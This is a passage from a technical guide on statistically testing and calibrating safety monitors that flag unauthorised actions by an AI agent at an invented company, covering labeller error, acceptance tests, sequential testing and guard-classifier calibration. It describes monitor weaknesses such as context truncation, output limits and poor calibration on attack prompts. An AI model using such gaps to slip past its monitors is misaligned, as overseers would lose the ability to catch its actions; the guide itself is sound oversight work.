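The company applies the formula to each row of the table. Among the 715 sessions without an alert, the labelled share is 3.64%, so the true share is (3.64% − 2%) ÷ 0.78, or 2.1%, which is 15 sessions. Among the 285 with an alert, the labelled share is 80%, and the formula gives a true share of 100%. The corrected miss rate is 15 out of 300, or 5%.

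The formula requires the labeller's error rates, which the company estimates by having trusted experts label a sample of the same sessions. Small mistakes in these estimates matter. If the labeller's false-positive rate were really 3% but the company used 2%, the corrected miss rate would come out at 7.8%. With a sample of 200 harmless sessions, the estimated false-positive rate could easily be off by one percentage point.

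It may be simpler for an expert to check the 26 sessions that the labeller marked and the monitor passed. Removing the 14 harmless ones leaves 12 misses out of 240, which is 5% again.

Neither remedy works if the labeller and the monitor overlook the same sessions. In the example, the labeller overlooks 60 real cases. If those 60 included all 15 that the monitor missed, the miss rate measured after the expert's check would be zero, and the formula would give roughly zero.

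Shared mistakes are a particular risk when the labeller is a language model, especially if it is built on the same model as the monitor. Asking it several times helps less than collecting independent judgements, because its answers can be correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated judgements by one model. If the correlation between judgements were 0.5, five of them would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

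A language-model labeller's error rates can also depend on which model it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges by the number that the correction divides by, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Dividing by 0.09 greatly magnifies any error. Also in biology, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models, with high confidence, ranked the less accurate model higher.

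Lee and colleagues show that a labeller's error rates can carry over to a different set of cases if its mistakes depend only on the true label. Fiedler's results are a good reason to check that condition before relying on it. At the invented company, experts should recheck the labeller on a new sample of sessions whenever the agent changes.

### Training, threshold and acceptance data

The company needs three separate sets of labelled sessions. It uses one to train the monitor or refine its prompt, another to choose the threshold, and the last for the acceptance test.

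The threshold needs its own data because the company picks the value that works best on the sessions it uses to choose it. Part of that success is luck, so the miss rate will tend to be higher on new sessions. The company can't treat the error rates on the sessions used to choose the threshold as a fair test unless it uses a statistical method that accounts for this selection.

Every version of an incident has to go into the same set. Otherwise the monitor can pass the acceptance test by recognising sessions very like those it trained on. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* kept each attack and its near-duplicate in the same set when it divided 40,000 examples. It then froze the split and scored each detector at a threshold of 0.5, with no tuning. The company should also keep sessions from the same user or code repository together.

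The company should use the acceptance set only once. Suppose a monitor's true miss rate is 7%, and the company will accept it if it misses at most 5% of 300 independent test cases. The monitor has about a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests ten such monitors and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three.

The same problem arises if a monitor fails and the engineers study the sessions it missed. They can learn a lot from them, but those sessions then become training data, and the next version needs a new acceptance set. The company should therefore prepare more than one set at the start. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test material under controlled access. Within one company, a separate team could keep the acceptance sets and give the engineers only the error rates.

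### What to freeze

An acceptance result applies to a complete configuration. Before anyone opens the acceptance set, the company records and fixes:

- the monitor, including every model or probe in a chain
- the prompt, if the monitor has one
- the threshold
- the version of the monitored model
- context handling, meaning which parts of a session the monitor reads and what it drops when a session is too long
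- the output limit, or how much text the monitor may generate for each verdict
- the numerical precision of the computation, and how many sessions the hardware processes together

Some of these can greatly change the results. Fomin tried four sets of instructions on the same language-model reviewer. The set that caught the fewest hidden attacks caught 11%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, and the set that caught the most caught 93%, with a false-alarm rate of 18.9%. A probe's results can depend just as much on the monitored model. In the tests on held-out datasets, probes built on one open-weight model caught 98.9% of the attacks in one dataset, while probes built on another model caught none.

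Context handling is easier to overlook. If the monitor reads only the last part of a long session, it misses any file the agent deleted near the beginning. A test set of short sessions would not reveal this problem.

Setting the output limit too low can disable a monitor completely. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked three reasoning models to rate the risk of 100 prompts with a single number. Reasoning models generate hidden text before they answer, and that text counts towards the limit. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of the models returned a valid score for any prompt. With 500 tokens, each returned valid scores for at least 99 prompts, and those scores perfectly separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

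Leong's software scored an empty reply as 1.0, the highest risk, so at first the failure looked like a tendency to flag everything. If the software had defaulted to the lowest risk, the same failure would have let every harmful prompt through.

A token limit that works for harmless cases may be too low for harmful ones. With o3, half the replies to harmless prompts were valid at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with an attack string attached needed 117 to reach the same rate. At 70 tokens, o3 returned no valid score for any of the ten harmful prompts. The harmful prompts also differed from the others in length and wording, and Leong measured this gap on o3 alone, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But a company that chose its limit by watching ordinary traffic, which is nearly all harmless, could set it too low without noticing.

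The acceptance test needs a rule for invalid outputs, such as empty replies, timeouts and text that the software cannot read as a score. An invalid output counts as a miss on a problem session and as a false alarm on a harmless one, whatever default the software assigns it. Suppose the monitor returns no valid verdict on 20 of 300 problem sessions and misses 12 of the other 280. Excluding the invalid outputs gives a miss rate of 4.3%, which would appear to meet the limit, but counting them gives 10.7% (32 of 300).

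In live use, the safest response to an invalid output is to pause the session, but this takes reviewers' time. If 0.1% of sessions produced an invalid output, the company would have about 10,000 more sessions to review each month, roughly doubling the workload.

Numerical precision has subtler effects, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the number format and on how many inputs the hardware processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open-weight models and compared their verdicts on the same examples under different settings. When the probes read only the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. When they read the 20th token of the model's response, 2.8% changed. Accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points in the second case because about as many verdicts flipped one way as the other.

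Most of those flips happened because the monitored model had generated different text. At the 20th token, 12.9% of verdicts changed where a rounding difference had led the model to choose different words, compared with about 0.15% where the words matched. The probes were therefore stable, and their ability to rank examples hardly changed. Khatri tested the probes on film reviews and spam messages, and expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they work at low false-alarm rates on harder cases.

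Matching error rates don't prove that the company's live system behaves like the one it tested. Before launch, the company should run a few thousand stored sessions through both systems and compare the verdicts one by one. Both systems receive identical text, so if more than a handful of verdicts differ, the company should check whether somebody changed a setting.

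## Running a fixed-threshold acceptance test

Once the monitor is frozen and the acceptance set is ready, the company runs the problem sessions through the monitor and counts the misses. It needs to decide beforehand the maximum number of misses that would still support the claim that the true miss rate is below 5%.

A monitor with a true miss rate above 5% could still miss no more than 5% of the test sessions by luck, so that result alone isn't enough to accept it.

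### How few misses are enough

Suppose the monitor's true miss rate is *p* and the *n* problem sessions are independent. The number of misses, *X*, then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at most *x* misses is:

P(*X* ≤ *x*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *x*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick which *i* of the *n* sessions the monitor misses.

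The company sets *p* to its limit of 5% and accepts the monitor only if the probability of that many misses or fewer is 5% or less. With 300 sessions, the probability is 3.4% for 8 or fewer misses and 6.5% for 9 or fewer. The monitor can therefore miss at most 8, an observed rate of 2.7%.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the miss rate. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound (1934) is the value of *p* at which the probability of seeing *x* misses or fewer is 5%. For 15 misses in 300 sessions, the bound is 7.6%. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking the bound and checking the probability always lead to the same decision.

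With no misses, the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the bound is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3 ÷ *n*

This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Zero misses in 59 independent problem sessions support a miss rate below 5%. The company would need 299 sessions without a miss to support a rate below 1%, and 2,995 to support a rate below 0.1%. At 100 real unauthorised actions a month, the company would take two and a half years to collect 2,995, even if it found every one.

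These figures assume independent sessions. The 300 sessions that a language model wrote from 30 incidents are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, which would probably be too few even if the monitor missed none of the 300.

### The chance of passing

An operating characteristic curve plots a monitor's chance of passing against its true miss rate. The company can draw the curve before collecting data, because the curve depends only on the number of test sessions and the number of misses allowed. The table gives points on the curves for two tests of the 5% requirement.

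| True miss rate | Chance of passing: 59 sessions, no misses allowed | Chance of passing: 181 sessions, up to 4 misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 55% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% |
| 3% | 17% | 37% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 7% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

In acceptance sampling, the consumer's risk is the risk of accepting a bad monitor, and the producer's risk is the risk of rejecting a good one. The two tests have almost the same consumer's risk at the 5% limit, but very different producer's risks. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% fails the smaller test 45% of the time and the larger one 4% of the time.

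The smaller test is therefore a poor choice unless problem sessions are very expensive. A monitor five times better than the requirement fails it almost half the time, so a failure would be weak evidence that a monitor is bad. A failure would also tempt the engineers to try again with 59 new problem sessions, which gives a bad monitor a second chance to pass.

Even the larger test is too small for a monitor that only just meets the requirement. By a normal approximation, a monitor with a true miss rate of 3% needs about 630 sessions for an 80% chance of passing, and one with a true miss rate of 4% needs about 2,700. The company should use pilot data to estimate the miss rate before it decides how many sessions to build. If the estimate is about 4%, improving the monitor may cost less than building enough sessions to show that it meets the requirement.

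The false-alarm limit of 0.1% needs its own test, but harmless sessions are plentiful. With 100,000 of them, the binomial rule allows at most 83 false alarms. A monitor with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.07% would pass about 94% of the time.

The monitor has to pass both tests, so the company can run each at 95% confidence without correcting for multiple tests. If the monitor breaks either limit, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing both.

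### Stopping early

At 95% confidence, the company could accept a monitor with no misses in 59 sessions, or with at most one in 93, two in 124, three in 153 or four in 181. Each of these tests is valid if the company chooses it beforehand. If the company instead starts with 59 sessions, moves to the next size each time the monitor fails, up to 181, and accepts at the first success, a monitor with a true miss rate of 5% passes about 12% of the time.

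The sequential probability ratio test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, allows a check after every session while keeping the risks under control. The company chooses a good miss rate, such as 1%, and an unacceptable one, here 5%. After *n* sessions with *x* misses, it calculates how much more likely those results would be at the unacceptable rate:

likelihood ratio = (0.05 ÷ 0.01)ˣ × (0.95 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ⁻ˣ

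Each miss multiplies the ratio by 5, and each catch multiplies it by about 0.96. If the company wants about a 5% risk of each kind of wrong decision, it rejects the monitor when the ratio reaches 19 (95% divided by 5%) and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Between those values, it tests another session.

The company accepts the monitor after 72 sessions with no misses, or after 112 sessions with one miss. It rejects the monitor if there are two misses in the first 8 sessions.

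On average, a monitor with a true miss rate of 1% needs about 110 sessions and one with a rate of 5% needs fewer than 100, compared with 181 in the fixed test. The saving nearly disappears at a true rate of about 2.5%, where the evidence does not consistently favour passing or failing the monitor and some tests run well past 181 sessions. The company should therefore set a maximum number of sessions in advance and fail any monitor that reaches it without passing.

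The sequential test saves labels only if the company produces or labels sessions one at a time, as it might when paying experts for each case. The sessions also have to come in random order, because a run of easy cases at the start could end the test too soon.

### When the data cannot support a pass

Priye and colleagues study systems that act only when a prediction seems reliable, such as a moderation system that blocks some comments automatically and leaves the rest to people. They measure error as the share of automatic decisions that are wrong. This differs from a miss rate, but the binomial calculation is the same. They ask how likely a finite set of labelled cases is to certify the system at all.

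Suppose the limit on the error rate is 10%, the true error rate is 5%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence. One group of cases then needs 179 labelled decisions. If the developer wants separate certificates for fifty groups, with 95% confidence that all the certificates it issues are correct, each group needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407.

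The required sample size depends much less on the number of groups than on the distance between the true error rate and the 10% limit. Splitting the permitted 5% risk between fifty groups leaves 0.1% for each, which raises the required sample size by a factor of about 2.5. Moving the true error rate from 5% to 9% raises it almost thirtyfold, because the test then has to distinguish 9% from 10%.

Priye and colleagues found the same problem with real predictions. They tested a language-model agent that chose which software tools to call and was right 83% of the time. They could certify the agent to act on all the traffic at a required precision of 70%, but on only 17% of it when the requirement rose to 90%, and on 9% when each of four tool categories also needed its own certificate. The corresponding figures for a comment-moderation classifier at the 90% requirement were 97% and 85%. Each result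 comes from a single trained model, so other agents and classifiers could do better or worse.

The invented company faces a similar choice if it wants a 5% miss-rate limit for each of ten kinds of unauthorised action. It could accept the monitor only if it passes all ten tests. This rule needs no correction for multiple testing, for the same reason as with the false-alarm test, but it gives a good monitor ten chances to fail. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% for every kind, tested on 181 sessions of each, would pass all ten tests only about 69% of the time.

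Alternatively, the company could rely on the monitor for whichever kinds pass and use other safeguards for the rest. It would then need to split the 5% risk across the ten tests, which would raise the minimum for a kind with no misses from 59 sessions to 104.

The permitted risk doesn't have to be split equally among groups. Priye and colleagues gave more of it to groups that were close to passing. This increased the certified share of traffic by 3.8 percentage points on average when they knew the true error rates, and by 1.1 points when they estimated them. The company would have to set the split before the acceptance test.

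### Choosing and certifying a threshold together

So far, the company has chosen its threshold on separate data. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to choose and certify a threshold on the same labelled cases. With this method, the company could need one fewer set of problem sessions.

The company lists the candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, it starts by assuming that the true miss rate is above 5%, then calculates the probability of seeing as few misses as it did if the rate were exactly 5%. This probability is the *p*-value. A small *p*-value is evidence that the threshold is safe.

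Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% risk by the number of thresholds. With ten candidates, each has to pass at 0.5%, so the monitor may miss at most 5 of 300 sessions instead of 8.

Fixed-sequence testing wastes less data. The company starts at the lowest threshold, where the monitor misses least, and moves upwards. It tests each threshold at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

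Suppose the ten thresholds, from lowest to highest, produce 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 11 and 19 misses in 300 sessions. Fixed-sequence testing certifies the first eight, while the Bonferroni correction certifies only the first six. The company would use the eighth because higher thresholds cause fewer false alarms. It would then test the false-alarm rate at that threshold on its separate harmless sessions.

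Angelopoulos and colleagues tried a related method on an image classifier that also had to reject unfamiliar images. They allowed a 10% chance of exceeding their error limits, and the method exceeded them in 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

### A guarantee on average

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee but allows more misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a formula that, for a miss rate, amounts to choosing the highest threshold at which:

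(misses + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ permitted miss rate

With 300 sessions and a 5% limit, the company could allow 14 misses. This guarantees a miss rate of at most 5% on average. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the next case and the random choice of labelled cases used to set the threshold, so a particular threshold can still have a miss rate above 5%.

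The company will run a single threshold, so an unlucky choice would affect every month until somebody replaced it. If the company could set the threshold at any value, the true miss rate would exceed 5% for about 46% of possible test sets. The medical example in Angelopoulos and colleagues shows the same spread. They set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that a model missed, using 1,000 labelled images. Over 1,000 random splits, the missed share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it exceeded 10% in many splits. Some of that spread comes from the limited number of images used for checking.

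The company's requirement is also an average, but over months of using one monitor, so the company should use the binomial rule or fixed-sequence testing. Conformal risk control makes more sense for an organisation that sets many thresholds, or resets one often, and cares about the overall result.

The method also needs a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The loss meets this condition when the setting is a threshold, because lowering the threshold can only turn misses into catches. It may not when the setting is the amount of text a reviewer reads, since extra context could help with some sessions and distract from the problem in others. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail badly in such cases. They fix this by scoring each setting by its worst result at that setting or any more cautious one, which can make the test very strict. Learn then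 Test doesn't need the condition.

### What it costs to test many rules

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested 315 rules for deciding when to trust an image classifier, one for each combination of five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of labelled dataset. To have 95% confidence in all of them at once, Gogulapati tested each at a level of 0.05 ÷ 315, or about 0.016%, instead of the 5% that would apply to a single rule.

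With 1,000 labelled images, the rule chosen for one of the best scores accepted 846 predictions, 15 of them wrong, for an observed error rate of 1.8%. The upper bound on the error rate was 4.03%, but it would have been about 2.7% if that rule had been the only one tested. With 250 labelled images, two of the five scores could not meet a 5% limit at any threshold, while each of the other three could be used to certify about 71% of predictions.

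If the invented company tested 315 rules in this way, a rule with no misses would need 171 problem sessions instead of 59. The number of sessions only nearly triples because it grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. The company can avoid most of this increase by using its development data to choose a few rules before the acceptance test.

The study used one training run and clean images only. Gogulapati warns that its name is no evidence that the method detects distribution shift.

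### Using evidence from before the test

A 95% confidence level describes how often the test would pass a bad monitor, not the probability that an accepted monitor is good. Suppose 10% of the monitors a company tests have a true miss rate of 1%, and the other 90% are at the 5% limit. With 181 sessions and up to 4 misses allowed, about 31% of the monitors that pass will have the 5% miss rate.

Bayesian inference can give the probability that the monitor is good, but it needs a prior, which states how likely each miss rate was before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a complete prior usually includes assumptions nobody can justify. When failures are rare, those assumptions can strongly affect the answer.

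Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues introduced in 2011 for safety-critical software, requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior. The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable result.

For example, the company might be 80% confident before the test that the miss rate is at most 1%. The least favourable prior puts that 80% at exactly 1% and the other 20% just above 5%, where a bad monitor is hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* sessions with no misses, the theorem that Zhao and colleagues prove gives:

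probability that the miss rate is below 5% = 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.95ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 38 sessions, compared with 59 for the binomial test. If the company were only 50% confident beforehand, it would need 72 sessions, and at 30% confidence it would need 92.

If the monitor misses once, the method needs a lower limit on the plausible miss rate, say 0.1%. Without a limit, the prior could put the 80% at a miss rate of zero. One miss would rule that out, and no number of later catches could restore the company's confidence. With the limit, the least favourable prior moves the 80% from 1% to 0.1%, because a miss would be most surprising there. The company would then need 110 sessions in total, compared with 93 for the binomial test.

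The choice of prior can matter even more. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered how much testing would support a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires 4,602 tasks without a failure. The least favourable prior consistent with a few facts about the uniform prior requires 46,861.

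Salako and Muhammad stress that the least favourable prior depends on the claim, the data and the stated beliefs, so a prior that is cautious for one claim may be optimistic for another. The calculation here also assumes independent cases, as the binomial test does. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the approach to cases that may be correlated, and later work in the same line found that even small correlations can change the result significantly.

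A company with a long record of similar monitors might be able to justify its 80%. For a first monitor, the figure would be little more than the engineers' opinion of their own work, yet it would cut the number of sessions by a third. The hypothetical company should base its decision on the binomial test, which doesn't use that opinion.

### The assumption these methods share

All of these methods assume that the labelled test cases and the live cases come from the same distribution. Conformal risk control relaxes this assumption slightly, but it still requires the labelled and live cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally probable in any order.

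The company's test set doesn't clearly meet this condition. The company built most of the problem sessions itself, so they are not a random sample of the unauthorised actions its agent takes in use. If the monitor misses 4 of 181 elicited sessions, the result supports a miss rate below 5% for sessions elicited in that way.

Suppose 80% of live unauthorised actions resemble the test sessions and the monitor misses 2% of those. The other 20% involve a database tool that the test left out, and the monitor misses half of them. The live miss rate is then 11.6%, or about 12 missed actions a month. Adding more of the same test sessions would make the company more certain of the 2% figure without revealing the problem with the database tool.

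## Checking whether the scores are calibrated

Most monitors produce a score between 0 and 1. A monitor is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies of problems, so that, for example, 80% of sessions with a score of 0.8 contain a problem. Uncalibrated scores are easy to mistake for probabilities because they fall in the same range.

The hypothetical company doesn't need calibrated scores to pass its acceptance test, because it pauses every session that scores above one fixed threshold and has measured the error rates at that threshold. If it squared every score and the threshold, the monitor would still pause the same sessions.

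Calibration matters once the company uses the size of a score. Suppose reviewers open alerts in order of expected harm, which is probability times damage. An alert with a 2% chance of a leaked password, at 100 units of damage, has an expected harm of 2. An alert with a 20% chance of a deleted branch, at 5 units, has an expected harm of 1, so reviewers open it second. If the true chance of the leak were only 0.5%, its expected harm would be 0.5, and reviewers should open the branch alert first. The company would also need calibrated scores to decide which alerts to send to a stronger reviewer, or to estimate the number of unauthorised actions by adding up scores.

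### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, the company sorts labelled sessions into bins by score. A reliability diagram plots the share of sessions in each bin that contain real problems against the bin's mean score. For a calibrated monitor, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the scores are too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (sessions in bin ÷ all sessions) × |share of real problems − mean score|

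Here is the calculation for 200 test sessions:

| Score | Sessions | Mean score | Real problems | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 100 | 0.10 | 6 (6%) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 12 (30%) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 20 | 0.60 | 10 (50%) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 28 (70%) | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.09 or 9%.

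*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports the Brier score alongside ECE. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each score and the outcome (1 for a problem, 0 otherwise). If every session in the table has its bin's mean score, the Brier score is 0.149.

The Brier score also reflects how well the monitor separates problem sessions from harmless ones, which ECE does not measure. A monitor that gave all 200 sessions a score of 0.28, the overall share of problems, would have an ECE of zero but be useless for telling them apart. Its Brier score would be 0.202, which is worse than 0.149.

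### How a good average can hide bad alerts

In live use, nearly all the company's sessions fall in the lowest bin. Suppose the month's 10,095 alerts have a mean score of 0.9, and the other 9,989,905 sessions have a mean score of 0.001. Only 95 of the alerts are real, so their scores overstate the probability that an alert is real by 89 percentage points. But alerts make up just 0.1% of sessions, so they add only 0.09 percentage points to the ECE. The total ECE is about 0.19%, which looks excellent.

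The Brier score is about 0.0008, which is close to perfect but about 80 times worse than the right baseline, a monitor that gives every session a score of zero. That monitor would have a Brier score of 0.00001.

Changing the bins may not help. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses bins that each hold the same number of cases. With ten such bins, the company's top bin would contain a million sessions, only about 1% of them alerts, and the gap would shrink to about one percentage point. Lek and colleagues also report the share of all cases that a classifier gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. That share is a better warning of serious mistakes, but it would still be only about 0.1% here. The company should measure calibration on the alerts alone.

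### Repairing the scores

The common repairs for poor calibration convert the monitor's scores without changing the monitor. Two of them work on the log-odds of a score *s*, defined as *z* = ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)).

Temperature scaling divides *z* by a single number *T*, the temperature. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The developer chooses the *T* that makes the labels in a held-out set most probable. Dividing by *T* keeps sessions in the same order and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

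Platt scaling replaces *z* with *a* × *z* + *b*, and the developer fits both numbers to labelled data. The extra number *b* moves every score up or down, so Platt scaling can correct a monitor that classifies sessions as unauthorised too often.

Isotonic regression finds the step function that best fits the labels without ever decreasing as the score rises. Suppose equal numbers of sessions score 0.6 and 0.7, and 50% of the first group but only 40% of the second are real problems. Isotonic regression gives both groups a probability of 45%. Because it uses no fixed formula, it can correct more complicated errors than the other methods, but it needs more labels. It can also give many sessions the same score, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from.

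No calibration method is always best. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the simplest method, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) predicted the chance that image-controlled systems would stay safe. It found that isotonic regression worked best for a racing car and a related method for the other two systems.

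The company should fit any repair to the scores on development data, not on the acceptance set. If it applies its threshold to the repaired scores, the repair becomes part of the frozen monitor, and the company has to apply the same repair to the threshold.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

A monitor trained on equal numbers of problem and harmless sessions will give scores that are far too high when problems are rare. Bayes' rule gives the correction, and it is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of a problem divided by the probability of no problem:

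odds given the score = prevalence odds × likelihood ratio

A score's likelihood ratio is how many times more often problem sessions get that score than harmless ones do. If problem and harmless sessions are equally common, the prevalence odds are 1. A calibrated score of 0.9 then means odds of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, so the likelihood ratio is also 9. Lek and colleagues also assume equally common classes when they turn their classifier's likelihood ratio into a probability.

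At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the prevalence odds are 1 ÷ 99,999. The odds for the same session are therefore 9 ÷ 99,999, a probability of about 0.009%. For any two prevalences, the rule is:

live odds = test odds × (live prevalence odds ÷ test prevalence odds)

The company subtracts about 11.5 from the log-odds of every score. Platt scaling can do this through *b*, but temperature scaling can't, because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

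The correction magnifies small errors in scores near 1. An equal-class score of 0.999 becomes 1.0%, while 0.9999 becomes 9.1%. The company can't reliably distinguish those two scores with a balanced test set of 2,000 sessions, so it has to check the corrected probabilities on live alerts.

The correction is valid only under label shift, because it assumes that the likelihood ratio for each score stays the same. Suppose the company opens its agent to database engineers, and harmless sessions now score 0.9 ten times as often as before. The likelihood ratio for that score falls from 9 to 0.9, and the true probability falls to 0.0009%, a tenth of what the correction gives. To apply the correction, the company also needs to know the live prevalence, which it may have to estimate without labels.

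### What measurements of safety classifiers show

Guo and colleagues found that neural networks could become worse calibrated even as they made fewer classification errors. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) then ran a large comparison of methods under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. Accuracy and calibration both deteriorated, according to the summary of the results in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021). Researchers later found similar problems in safety classifiers.

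*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine classifiers on 12 benchmarks. It measured calibration using confidence, the probability a classifier gives to its own verdict of safe or unsafe. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for models' responses. On prompts written to get round a model's safety training, the classifier WildGuard had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

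They also tested where the labels for temperature scaling should come from. These are some of the ECEs on one benchmark, WildGuardMix:

| Classifier and task | No scaling | Temperature from another benchmark | Temperature from 100 WildGuardMix labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

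A hundred relevant labels helped in every case, but a temperature fitted to other data barely helped Llama Guard 3 on prompts and made its calibration worse on responses. Without any labels, a developer can use contextual calibration, which measures a classifier's bias on an empty input and adjusts for it. The results were inconsistent. For example, the method cut Llama Guard 2's average ECE on prompts from 22.9% to 20.0% but raised it on responses from 23.2% to 30.2%.

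More recent classifiers still have these problems. Lek and colleagues compared 13, including their own LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average ECE at 8.75%. The largest Qwen3Guard model was best at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but its ECE was 13.8%. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had nearly equal ECEs, 12.7% and 12.6%, but Llama Guard 4's log loss, which penalises confident mistakes especially heavily, was more than three times NemoGuard's.

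The format of the input can affect calibration more than the choice of classifier does. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open classifiers on three benchmarks, one of agents using tools and two that applied custom policies. Every classifier had an ECE above 30% on at least one benchmark. PolicyGuard-4B, for instance, had an ECE of 8.2% on one policy benchmark and 45.0% on the agent benchmark.

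Pham and colleagues trained their own classifier on several versions of each case, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent record. They penalised it when its confidence on one version did not match the probability it gave the correct label on the others. Its average ECE on the three benchmarks was 7.9%, compared with 18.5% for temperature scaling and 30% for the same classifier without calibration.

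They then set a confidence threshold at which the classifier would classify at least 80% of development cases and defer the rest to a reviewer. On the three benchmarks, the uncalibrated version classified only 34% to 42% of cases, so a reviewer expecting 20% of cases would have received about three times as many. The calibrated version classified 73% to 78%. It also made more mistakes on the cases it classified, because the uncalibrated version had classified only the easiest ones.

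Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3% for a classifier of text and images, and reduced it to 1.5% by fitting a single temperature. A competing classifier that wrote out its reasoning gave 99.8% of cases a score of almost exactly 0 or 1, which leaves little room to adjust a threshold. When Na allowed only 1% false alarms, that classifier kept about a tenth of its recall.

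Na also found that deferring the least confident half of cases cut the error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%, and credits calibration for this. But temperature scaling doesn't change which half is least confident, so the result is evidence of good ranking rather than calibration. The invented company also couldn't defer half of all cases, because it would have to review 5 million sessions a month.

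A published ECE also depends on how researchers ran the classifier. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard model on one moderation dataset, while Pham and colleagues report 4.5%. Lek and colleagues used the model's strict mode, which may explain part of the difference. The company therefore has to measure calibration on its own system rather than rely on a published figure.

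### Calibration within groups and verdicts

A monitor can be well calibrated on average and still give the wrong scores for particular groups. Suppose it gives a score of 0.3 to 1,000 web-development sessions and 1,000 database sessions. If 10% of the web sessions and 50% of the database sessions are real problems, the average is 30% and the monitor looks perfectly calibrated. But the score is three times the true rate for web sessions and far below the true rate for database sessions.

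Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from another model, Solar. The groups contained only 69 and 45 responses, and small samples can inflate ECE, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Na's classifier, by contrast, was overconfident by similar amounts on text and images. Its mean confidence was 89.5% on text, where it was right 84.7% of the time, and 83.5% on images, where it was right 79.9% of the time.

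Averages can also hide a difference between "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, especially when researchers measure confidence. If a monitor gives 1,000 verdicts at 95% confidence and 950 are correct, the ECE is zero. But if those 950 include 890 of the 900 "safe" verdicts and only 60 of the 100 "unsafe" ones, an alert at 95% confidence is correct 60% of the time. The company should check the two types of verdict separately, and it may need to calibrate them separately too.

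### A criterion for the company

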